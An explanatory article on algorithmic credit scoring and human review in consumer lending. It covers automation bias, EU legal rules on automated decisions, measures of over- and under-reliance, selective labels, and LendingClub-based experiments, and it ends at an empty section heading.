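# Algorithmic decision support in consumer lending: automation bias and what the studies have found

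## How algorithms and people share a lending decision

In algorithmic decision support for consumer lending, a computer program assesses a loan application and a person makes the final decision. The program usually produces a credit score, a number that ranks applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. Some programs also recommend approving or rejecting the loan, sometimes with an amount, an interest rate and a term. Lenders use them for personal loans, credit cards, car loans and mortgages. If the output takes effect without anyone looking at it, the decision is fully automated and no longer counts as decision support.

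A lender can err by approving a borrower who then defaults (a false approval) or refusing an applicant who would have repaid (a false rejection). The person who reviews the algorithm's advice may catch these errors or add new ones. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. The harm from either depends a good deal on the stage of the process at which the person is involved.

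### One application, from credit file to decision

Suppose a woman in Germany asks her bank to lend her €10,000 over four years. She states her income, rent, job and existing debts. The bank adds her credit file, the record that a credit bureau keeps of her accounts, past loans and missed payments. All of this is hard information, meaning facts that a lender can record as data. If she mentions at the counter that her employer is about to make her contract permanent, that is soft information, and the bank may never enter it into the computer.

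A statistical model then turns the file into a score. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the principle behind the scores of SCHUFA, a German credit bureau: the bureau assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group did. A common way to do this is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default *p* as

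p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income or number of missed payments, and each *b* is a weight that the model's builders estimate from the records of earlier borrowers. Lenders often rescale the result so that a higher score means lower risk.

Lenders turn a score into a decision by setting a cut-off. In the simplest case, which leaves out the applicant's own costs, the lender gains an amount *G* if the borrower repays and loses an amount *L* if she defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the lender can expect a profit when (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G / (G + L). With an illustrative gain of €800 and loss of €6,000, the break-even probability is 800 / 6,800, or about 11.8%. One false approval then costs the lender as much as seven and a half false rejections, which helps to explain why a lender might refuse people who would probably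 have repaid.

Many lenders use two cutoffs instead of one. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of interviews by a Berlin research institute, describes German banks that feed the bureau's score into an internal traffic-light model. Green means approval and red means rejection. Yellow means the result is unclear, so a risk analyst reviews the applicant's finances and makes the final decision. If our bank shows green for an estimated risk below 6% and red above 15%, an applicant at 9% goes to the analyst.

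People are most visibly involved in reviewing borderline cases, but they also have other roles. Front-desk staff help applicants fill in the form, and a mistyped income changes the score before anyone has judged the application. According to HIIG, these employees can see the scores but have no authority to decide cases where the signal is clear. They can sometimes get an exception made. One adviser recalled an application from parents on parental leave. He had not thought the bank could offer them a mortgage, but a caseworker told him to process the application manually. A final decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation is called an override. At some lenders, staff may also change the terms, for instance by offering €7,000 instead of €10,000. After a refusal, someone may have to hear the applicant's complaint.

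These positions give people different chances to help or harm. Yellow cases lie near the break-even point, where approval and rejection have similar expected value for the lender, so a mediocre analyst does limited damage there. An employee who overrides red signals is approving applicants with high estimated risk, and needs information the model lacks. Someone who handles complaints sees almost only rejections, because applicants who got the loan have no reason to complain, so she can correct mistaken rejections but rarely mistaken approvals.

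The analyst also gets lopsided feedback. If she approves a loan and the borrower defaults, the bank finds out, but if she refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody at the bank learns of it. Years of experience can therefore teach her about mistaken approvals but very little about mistaken refusals.

### How much lending runs without a person

Some lenders have largely removed the analyst from lending decisions. Upstart, a US company whose models more than 100 banks and credit unions use, stated in an investor notice for its February 2026 earnings call that over 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. This self-reported figure covers only loans that were made, so it does not show how many refusals were automated. It also covers only Upstart's staff, and employees of the partner banks may have intervened. Upstart built its business on automation, so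 its figure cannot be generalised to high-street banks, let alone to consumer lending as a whole.

A bank can automate nearly all its clear cases with rigid if-then rules, which are a very old technology. The German procedures that HIIG describes consist mostly of such rules, and adaptive AI is not yet widely used there to assess creditworthiness.

A decision can be fully manual, fully automated, or shared between a person and a computer in several ways. *Trust, automation bias and aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021), a review of research on algorithmic decisions that uses credit scoring as its example, lists some of them: a computer may offer several options or only one, wait for a person's approval, or act unless a person vetoes it. In lending, a bare score beside the application influences the analyst least. A recommendation to reject has more influence, and a rejection that takes effect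 unless the analyst stops it within the hour has more still. All of these count as decision support, but a finding about one may not hold for another.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and so to adopt the aid's errors. The idea comes from aviation. Cockpit systems took over much of the flying and left pilots to watch instruments, and researchers found that crews sometimes missed failures or trusted a display over other evidence. The same concern arose in pipeline control rooms and other workplaces where operators supervise machinery.

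Researchers divide the resulting errors into omission and commission. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose an applicant took out a large loan elsewhere last week and the credit bureau has not yet recorded it, so the system raises no warning. The bank statements attached to the application show the new debt, but the analyst, seeing no warning, does not open them, and the bank wrongly approves the loan.

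An error of commission occurs when a person acts on the aid's wrong advice. Suppose the bureau has merged an applicant's file with that of a namesake who defaulted, and the system recommends rejection. The analyst rejects the application even though she has papers showing a different date of birth and address. Commission errors can also produce false approvals, if the mistaken file makes a bad risk look good.

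Gsenger and Strle, drawing on an earlier review by Parasuraman and Manzey, give three explanations for why a competent employee might follow a decision aid too readily. People like to save mental effort, and following the aid is an easy rule. They may believe the computer has greater analytical power than they do. They may also work less hard when they share a task with a machine, much as members of a team sometimes leave the checking to each other. The remedy depends on the cause, so a smaller caseload might help an analyst who is saving effort but would do little for one who believes the model's decisions are better.

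The same review reports that aids which recommend a specific action seem more likely to produce automation bias than aids which only help people analyse information. If that is also true in lending, an analyst who sees "reject" is at greater risk than one who sees a score and the facts behind it. But most of the evidence comes from outside finance, and Gsenger and Strle describe research on these attitudes in credit scoring as scarce.

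Automation complacency, a related term, refers to poor monitoring of a system that usually works. It is most likely when the system is highly reliable, and people detect more failures when the system fails occasionally. A better credit model makes fewer wrong recommendations, but staff may also catch a smaller share of them. Complacency and automation bias overlap, since an analyst who misses a problem the system didn't flag fits either description.

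Agreement with an algorithm does not by itself show bias. Gsenger and Strle cite child-welfare caseworkers in Pennsylvania who tended to move their own risk estimates towards a model's. The caseworkers may have set aside their own judgement, or they may have learned something from a useful estimate, and their estimates would change in the same way in both cases. It therefore helps to distinguish over-reliance, which researchers can observe once they know the right answer, from automation bias, which is a claim about the person's thinking. Formal measures of reliance build on that distinction.

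Algorithm aversion, the opposite risk, is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. An analyst shows aversion if she rejects advice from a computer that she would have accepted from a colleague. If the advice was right, the result is under-reliance, which human-factors researchers also call disuse. An analyst who overrides a rejection because she has information the model lacked, such as a signed employment contract, is not showing aversion, and her override may be excellent.

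How much people trust an algorithm seems to depend on the kind of task. In one study that Gsenger and Strle describe, participants found decisions by algorithms and by people equally trustworthy for mechanical tasks, but trusted the algorithm less for tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as scheduling staff. Lending involves both kinds of task. Adding up debts and income is mechanical, but judging whether a gap in someone's employment is a bad sign seems to require understanding people. The same loan officer could plausibly rely too much on the score in routine files and too little in unusual ones.

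### Peer-to-peer lending and the LendingClub records

Much of the experimental research uses peer-to-peer loans, which individuals fund through an online platform rather than a bank. The platform checks each applicant's credit file, rejects many applicants, and grades the remaining loans by estimated risk. At LendingClub, long one of the largest such platforms in the United States, grades ran from A for the safest loans to G for the riskiest and largely determined the interest rate.

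Investors then chose among the listed loans. Each listing showed the loan's amount, purpose, grade and rate, along with details such as the borrower's income and length of employment. Investors could put as little as $25 into a loan, which let them spread their money over hundreds of borrowers. The platform earned fees, and the investors bore the loss if a borrower defaulted. The grade served as algorithmic advice and the investors made the decision, but they were deciding where to put their savings and could not grant or refuse credit on behalf of a bank. LendingClub stopped selling these investments to individuals at the end of 2020 and bought a bank soon afterwards.

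For years LendingClub let anyone download its loan records, which cover more than two million loans. This made them unusually convenient for experiments on advice, since banks seldom release customer files. Researchers can also check whether the borrower repaid a finished loan, which is impossible with an invented one. They can train a model on some of the loans, show participants others with the model's predictions, and count how often people follow the model when it is wrong. The facts about each loan fit on a single screen, and participants can form an opinion without training in banking.

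The most serious gap in the records concerns the applicants whom LendingClub refused. The company published a separate file of declined applications, but it has only a few fields, such as the amount requested and a risk score, and it cannot show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Every loan in the main file had already passed one algorithmic screen. When a participant in an experiment rejects a good loan from that file, she is turning down someone the platform had accepted. The experiment therefore tests a narrower decision than a bank makes when it considers all its applicants.

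The records also contain almost no soft information, and participants cannot call a borrower to ask about a missing year in her employment history. Experiments using these loans therefore remove much of the advantage a human reviewer is supposed to have, so poor results from participants do not establish how well an experienced loan officer would do after an interview. In addition, borrowers with low grades paid higher interest rates, and the higher instalments may themselves have made default more likely. The data are well suited to showing how people respond to advice about a fixed set of facts, but much less suited to showing what a bank would gain or lose by removing its staff.

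### Why the law keeps a person involved

In the European Union, lenders involve a person in the decision partly for legal reasons. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and lists inaccurate data and discriminatory effects among the reasons for concern. A person who can re-examine the file and hear from the applicant is meant to be a safeguard against both.

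The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the applicant never invokes it. A lender may still make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Where the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The Court requires the same minimum of any national law that authorises automated decisions.

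It can be hard to establish whether a decision is "solely" automated. A bank could argue that its decisions never are, since an employee signs each one, and a credit bureau could argue that it makes no decisions at all. SCHUFA made the second argument in the case that led to the 2023 judgment. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

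The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applies for a bank loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's act counted as a decision. The bureau would then owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the bureau calculated it.

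The judgment makes it legally relevant how often bank employees depart from a score, because a score they nearly always follow may count as the decision. But following a score closely can be sensible if the score is accurate. The legal test concerns how much the score affects the outcome, not whether employees follow it when it is wrong, which is what over-reliance means. The Court did not state how much reliance is "strong" or measure it, and took the German court's finding as given.

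The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer credit other than mortgages. According to the text of the Council of the EU, Article 18 applies wherever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The directive does not use the word "solely", so a loan is still covered when an analyst is involved. The consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give the lender her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If a lender refuses her application and the assessment was based on automated processing, it must tell her so and inform her of her right to human assessment. Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and must apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

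The right has limits. The lender reviews its own decision, and Article 18 does not require the reviewer to form an opinion before seeing the original score, so a reviewer prone to automation bias could repeat the first result. The reviewer also cannot make a lenient exception, because the lender may grant credit only where the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet their obligations.

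The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include consumer credit scoring, even where the score only supports a decision, and scores that a credit agency calculates for others to use. However, the Act's preamble excludes software that merely executes rules written by people, so some banks' traffic-light rules may not be covered, although the score used in them is.

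Awareness is a modest requirement, because an analyst can know that people over-rely on computers and still have only eight minutes for each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provision, argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The lender controls much of that context, including workload and the consequences for an employee who overrides the system.

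Lenders also have more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties for credit assessment. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

U.S. federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person review a credit decision. Instead, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets refused applicants learn the specific reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them dispute errors in their credit files.

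## How to tell over-reliance from sensible reliance

As the child-welfare example showed, agreeing with an algorithm is not in itself a sign of bias. If a bank's analysts agree with the credit model's recommendation in 96% of cases, the model may predict default better than they do. An analyst may also have reached the same view from the file before seeing the recommendation, in which case she agreed with the model without relying on it.

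*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often people changed their minds after seeing it. Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was right.

Accurate decisions can also be a misleading sign of sensible reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that AI outperforms people at many tasks, so a person who follows it blindly may do about as well as one who checks it. If decisions improve after a lender adds explanations to its scores, staff may understand the model better, or they may have stopped questioning a model that predicts better than they do.

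### Asking for a decision before the advice

Researchers learn more if they record what a person would have decided alone. They ask for a first decision, show the advice and then ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes for cases in which the first decision and the advice differ:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
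| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

If an analyst's decision before seeing the model's advice already matches it, the final decision can't show whether the analyst relied on the advice. Such matches are common in lending because the analyst and the model use much of the same information. If a debt is missing from the file, that omission may lead both to favor approval.

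Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first decisions a person keeps when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions they correct when the advice is right. An analyst needs high values on both, since someone who ignores all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Papers do not always count the same cases as over-reliance. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, count every wrong recommendation that a person follows. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person first disagreed. For example, an analyst might receive 100 wrong recommendations. In 60 cases, her first decision is also wrong and she keeps it. In the other 40, her first decision is right, but she switches to the wrong advice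 12 times. Her over-reliance is 72% on the first definition (72 of 100) and 30% on the second (12 of 40).

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note two drawbacks of asking people to decide before they see the advice: many real decisions include no such step, and people may cling to their first guess. When the researchers reanalysed an image-classification experiment, they found that people who answered first followed the advice less often and were less accurate. A loan officer who sees the score as soon as she opens the file may behave differently from a participant who must decide before seeing the advice.

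### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure of over-reliance needs no first decision:

share of wrong advice followed = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

This is the 72% in the example. It includes errors that the analyst would have made anyway, which researchers can remove by giving the same cases to a comparable group without advice:

effect of wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate on the same cases without advice

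If the unaided group errs on 60% of the cases and the group given wrong advice errs on 72%, the advice has added 12 percentage points to the error rate. The comparison works best when researchers assign people to the groups at random. Even then, the result is a net figure, because bad advice may prompt a few people to look again and correct themselves. Researchers also can't tell from this figure why people followed the advice, so it isn't enough by itself to establish automation bias.

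Judging reliance on an algorithm means weighing the harm from wrong advice against the benefit from right advice. Suppose an algorithm is right in 85% of cases. When it is wrong, its advice raises the staff's error rate by 12 percentage points, and when it is right, its advice lowers the rate by 8. Across all cases, the error rate falls by 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 12 = 5 points. The bank makes better decisions with the algorithm, even though its staff over-rely on it in some cases.

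When people give a number instead of a yes or no, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An officer first estimates the chance of default at 10%. After seeing the algorithm's estimate of 20%, she revises hers to 14%. Her weight of advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4, so she has moved 40% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely.

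Whether 0.4 is sensible depends on how accurate the officer's and the algorithm's estimates are. If neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the advice is the variance of the officer's errors divided by the sum of both variances. An officer as accurate as the algorithm should use a weight of 0.5. If her typical error is twice the algorithm's, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and at 0.4 she relies on the advice too little.

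The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. An officer who starts at 10%, is advised 11% and ends at 13% gets a weight of 3, although she has barely changed her mind. Researchers often cap or discard such values.

### The limits on joint accuracy

For a yes-or-no decision, the share of recommendations that are right (*a*) and the share that the person follows (*r*) set limits on how accurate the person and the algorithm can be together. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the recommendation is right and the person follows it. The person then follows wrong advice in a share *r* − *c* of cases, overrides right advice in *a* − *c*, and overrides wrong advice in the remaining 1 − *a* − *r* + *c*.

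The final decision is right if the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, so

accuracy = c + (1 − a − r + c) = 1 − a − r + 2c

The share *c* cannot exceed *a* or *r*, whichever is smaller. It also cannot fall below a + r − 1, or below zero. Putting these limits into the formula gives

|a + r − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − r|

Jakubik and colleagues apply this idea to an algorithm that is right in 66.7% of cases. They give an accuracy range of 43.3% to 77.7% for a person who follows 90% of its recommendations, but the correct range is 56.7% to 76.7%, because overriding 10% of recommendations can lower or raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Schoeffer and colleagues, a group that includes four of the same researchers, later published a general rule that gives the correct limits.

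Now take 1,000 applications. The algorithm gets 850 right, and the officer overrides 100 of its recommendations. The result depends on which ones she picks:

| Overrides that correct an error | Overrides that spoil a right recommendation | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 750 |
| 15 | 85 | 780 |
| 50 | 50 | 850 |
| 60 | 40 | 870 |
| 100 | 0 | 950 |

The second row shows the expected result if she picks her overrides at random. Since 85% of the recommendations are right, about 85 of her 100 overrides will replace a right recommendation with a wrong one, and accuracy will fall from 85% to 78%. She improves on the algorithm only if more than half of her overrides are right. If 60 of the 100 are right, accuracy rises to 87%.

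That officer still follows 90 of the 150 wrong recommendations, or 60%. An officer who overrides nothing follows all 150 and gets 850 decisions right, while the one who overrides at random follows 135 and gets 780 right. An officer can therefore follow a smaller share of the wrong recommendations and still make worse decisions overall.

An officer can also override so often that she cannot be more accurate than the algorithm. If the algorithm makes 150 errors, an officer who overrides it more than 300 times must reverse more correct recommendations than wrong ones. This limit falls as the algorithm becomes more accurate. For an algorithm that was right in 95% of cases, it would be 100 overrides.

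Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 at the lower accuracy limit to 1 at the upper one. If a person follows the algorithm at least as often as it is right, the score is the share of their overrides that correct an error. It is 0.15 for the random officer and 0.60 for the skilled one. The researchers recommend the score for comparing studies with different algorithms, but such comparisons need some care because the score expected by chance depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. Random overrides would score 0.40, rather than 0.15, against an algorithm that is wrong in 40% of cases.

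In a small sample, a person can also beat an algorithm by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an algorithm gets 7 of 10 cases right and a person overrides 3 of its decisions at random, the person has an 18.3% chance of getting more cases right than the algorithm. Many experiments give each participant only a few loans, so one participant's success is weak evidence of skill.

In principle, a loan officer should override the algorithm when she is more likely to be right than it is. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the AI whenever her own chance of being right is below some cutoff. As she raises the cutoff and defers more often, her accuracy increases until the cutoff equals the AI's chance of being right. Beyond that point her accuracy declines, because she defers on cases she would have judged better herself. Unlike the worker in the model, who knows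 her chance of being right, a loan officer has to guess.

### When accuracy and profit disagree

The calculations so far treat all errors alike and leave out the break-even rule described earlier. Under that rule, if a lender gains 100 on a repaid loan and loses 600 on a default, approval is profitable on average only when the chance of repayment exceeds 600 / 700, or about 85.7%.

An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying will probably repay, so approving her is the more accurate choice. But if the lender gains 100 when she repays and loses 600 when she defaults, approving her has an expected loss of 40 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40).

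Accuracy is especially misleading when most borrowers repay. Jakubik and colleagues report that about 80% of the finished loans in their LendingClub data were fully repaid. Someone who approved all of them would be right 80% of the time but, at the gain and loss assumed here, would lose an average of 40 per loan.

In the worked example, the officer who lowers accuracy could still leave the lender better off than the skilled officer does. Suppose the skilled officer's 60 successful overrides all approve good borrowers whom the algorithm wrongly rejected, which earns the lender 6,000. In her 40 mistaken overrides, she approves people who then default, which costs 24,000. Accuracy rises by 2 points, but the lender loses 18,000. Suppose the other officer's 15 successful overrides all stop loans that would have defaulted, which saves 9,000. In her 85 mistaken overrides, she rejects good borrowers,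 which costs 8,500 in lost profit. Accuracy falls by 7 points, but the lender gains 500.

An officer who trusts a score can still misread it. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a hypothetical loan manager who underestimates high probabilities, treating an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. If he applied the 85.7% threshold to his distorted figures, he would approve only applicants whose true chance of repayment exceeded about 97%. His decisions would look like algorithm aversion, but they would result from how he reads probabilities.

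Even a single decision can be hard to grade. If a borrower with a 95% chance of repaying loses her job and defaults, approving the loan was still sensible on the evidence available. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish grading reliance by its outcome from grading it by its strategy, meaning whether following the advice was the better bet at the time. They prefer the second, partly because rejecting wrong advice does not guarantee a right answer when there are many options. A yes-or-no loan decision avoids that problem, but an officer who rejects a recommended credit limit of €10,000 may choose another that is just as bad.

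### The rational benchmark

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the usual way of counting errors. The officer who overrides at random makes 220 errors, 135 by following wrong advice and 85 by overriding right advice. Most of her errors therefore count as over-reliance, yet she would do better if she followed the algorithm more.

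Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the file, the person's first decision and the algorithm's recommendation. She does not know whether the borrower will repay, but she knows how reliable the person and the algorithm are on similar files, and she chooses whichever decision has the higher expected payoff.

Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the final decision matches the advice:

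γ = Pr(final decision = advice | advice ≠ first decision)

Guo and colleagues treat the rational decision-maker's γ as the appropriate level of reliance, so a person over-relies if her own γ is higher and under-relies if it is lower. Because γ describes her overall tendency, she can under-rely in this sense and still follow plenty of wrong advice.

The framework then separates two ways of losing value. Suppose the algorithm again gets 850 of 1,000 applications right, and the officer first decides alone. They agree on 800 applications and are both right on 722 of them. In 80 of the 200 disagreements, the file contains a document that the algorithm cannot read. The officer is right in 60 of those and the algorithm in 20. In the other 120, the algorithm is right in 108 and the officer in 12.

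The rational decision-maker sides with the officer in the 80 files and with the algorithm in the 120, so her reliance level is 60%. Suppose the real officer follows the algorithm in 160 disagreements, which is 80%, and divides the 40 cases in which she keeps her own view evenly between the two kinds of file. Counting each right decision as one point gives these expected scores:

| Quantity | Meaning | Score |
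|---|---|---:|
| Baseline, R₀ | Always following the algorithm, the better of the two alone | 850 |
| Benchmark, R | The best choice between officer and algorithm in each case | 890 |
| Constrained benchmark, Rᵐ | The best choices for someone who follows the algorithm in 80% of disagreements | 870 |
| Observed performance, B | The real officer's result | 844 |

The two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = 20 / 40 = 0.50

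discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = 26 / 40 = 0.65

Reliance loss comes from following the algorithm too often or too seldom overall, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The term "discrimination loss" does not refer to discrimination against a group of borrowers. The losses add up to more than 1 here because the officer does worse than the baseline.

The distinction matters when a bank tries to improve the officer's decisions. Telling her how accurate the model is might correct her overall reliance, but to reduce her larger loss the bank must help her recognise files in which the model lacks a relevant fact. Guo and colleagues accept that in practice a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other too.

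They measure both losses in payoffs because distance from the best reliance level can exaggerate a problem. If the officer and the algorithm were equally poor at predicting default, any reliance level would produce about the same result. Payoffs can be amounts of money, so a lender could use a gain of 100 and a loss of 600 instead of counting correct decisions.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments, none of them about lending. When participants looked for fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than they were that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. In an experiment with law-school admission questions, participants with AI advice beat both the AI and unaided people. Following the AI somewhat too often lowered their performance only slightly, but following it on the wrong questions lowered it far more. In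 the third experiment, on predicting re-arrest, participants who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

To calculate the benchmark, researchers need the person's decision without advice and enough similar cases to estimate whether the person or the algorithm is more reliable on each kind. Almost every detailed loan file is unique, so a program that simulates the rational decision-maker may in effect memorise the outcomes and set a standard no one could meet. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper estimate of the benchmark and a lower one that groups similar cases. Their framework also assumes a choice between two recommendations, but a loan officer may choose a third option, such as a smaller loan.

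### Outcomes that lenders never see

All of these measures except the weight of advice require knowing the right answer, which lenders learn only for the loans they make. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012. The platform issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16.2%) defaulted, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. If LendingClub had funded every application, the default rate could in theory have been anywhere from 2.2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to 88.6%, if none had. Both extremes are implausible, but the repayment records alone cannot rule them out.

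A bank learns whether approved applicants repay their loans, but not whether rejected applicants would have. It can therefore count the cases in which staff followed bad advice to approve, but has no direct way to count those in which they followed bad advice to reject.

Researchers also cannot safely assume that approved applicants represent the rest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair credit algorithms are for all applicants. Soft information, such as an officer's impression of an applicant, makes the problem worse. Suppose two people have the same recorded income and debts, and an officer approves only the one who impressed her at interview. If the officer is a good judge, the approved borrower's repayment record will make people with that income and those debts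 look safer than they are. As D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the underlying difficulty is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

Lenders often try to fill the gap with "reject inference". As *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains, these methods estimate the missing outcomes, for example by giving more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected ones or by extending the observed pattern to riskier applicants. The results depend on assumptions that the lender usually cannot check without those outcomes.

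Differences between loan officers provide some real evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on the fact that an applicant whom one person refuses might have been approved by another. Suppose a bank assigns files at random to a lenient officer, who approves 70% of them, and a strict one, who approves 60%. Default rates on their loans are 12% and 10%. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the default rate among her additional borrowers is

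(0.70 × 12% − 0.60 × 10%) / 0.10 = 24%

If each repaid loan gains 100 and each default loses 600, the break-even default rate is 14.3%, so these additional loans lose money and the strict officer was right to refuse them as a group. The comparison provides no information about applicants whom both officers refuse.

Experiments on finished loans, such as LendingClub's, have actual outcomes only for people who received a loan. Some researchers replace the actual outcome with an estimate, as Jakubik and colleagues did when they graded participants against a model's calculation of the better decision. An error in that calculation can make a sensible override look like a mistake.

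A lender could get more direct evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, but this is expensive. With the same gain and loss, if 70% of them repaid, the lender would lose an average of 110 per loan, or 110,000 on a test of 1,000 loans.

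## Experiments with lay people judging loans

Many experiments on finished loans use students or crowd workers (people who do short online tasks for pay), who are easier to find than loan officers. Several measured something broad, such as how far people moved towards an algorithm's estimate or what they thought of it, instead of counting how often people followed wrong advice.

### Estimating risk with an algorithm's help

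Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. They kept the 206,913 loans in LendingClub's 2015 records that had ended in full repayment or default, and trained a model on seven facts: the borrower's income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's amount, interest rate, length and monthly instalment. The model was moderately good, giving a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer about 71% of the time.

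Each participant read short profiles of 40 borrowers, drawn from a random sample of 300 loans, and estimated each borrower's risk in steps of ten percentage points, but did not approve or reject anyone. The profiles contained only the seven facts that the model used.

Green and Chen paid $2 for taking part and up to $2 more for accuracy. They scored each estimate as

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

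where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. If the borrower repaid, an estimate of 0% scored 1, an estimate of 50% scored 0.75 and an estimate of 100% scored 0. A perfect score on one loan was worth five cents. Under this rule, participants could expect to earn most by reporting what they really believed.

The researchers assigned participants at random to six groups, which differed in how they saw the algorithm's estimate:

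| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---:|
| The profile only | 0.757 |
| The profile and the algorithm's estimate | 0.802 |
| The same, with the algorithm's estimate already filled in as the answer | No significant difference from 0.802 |
| The profile first, then the algorithm's estimate and a chance to revise | 0.813 |
| The algorithm's estimate and the facts that most raised or lowered it | No significant difference from 0.802 |
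| The algorithm's estimate and, after each answer, whether the borrower had defaulted | 0.779 |
| *The algorithm alone* | *0.823* |

The algorithm's advice helped, but no group did as well as the algorithm alone. People who saw only its estimate closed 68% of the gap between unaided participants and the algorithm, and those who gave their own answer before seeing it closed 82%. Groups that more often copied the algorithm's estimate tended to score higher, although with so few groups this pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

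These gains look smaller beside a very lazy strategy. In the sample, 26% of borrowers had defaulted, so someone who answered 30% every time could have expected a score of

1 − (0.26 × 0.7² + 0.74 × 0.3²) = 0.806

That is well above the unaided participants' score and slightly above the score of those who saw the algorithm's estimate. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from learning how common default was, and little from learning which borrowers were risky. Results from the group that answered first fit this explanation. Their initial estimates, made before they saw the algorithm's estimate for that borrower, scored 0.799 on average and improved sharply after the first loan. Green and Chen suggest that the algorithm's earlier estimates had trained these participants.

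Telling participants how each loan had ended made their estimates of default risk less accurate. After the first result, many began to answer as if they had to choose between default and repayment, and estimates of 0% became 2.8 times as common. An estimate of 0% earns the full five cents if the borrower repays and nothing if she defaults, so it is a poor choice when a quarter of borrowers default.

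### Knowing when to follow the estimate

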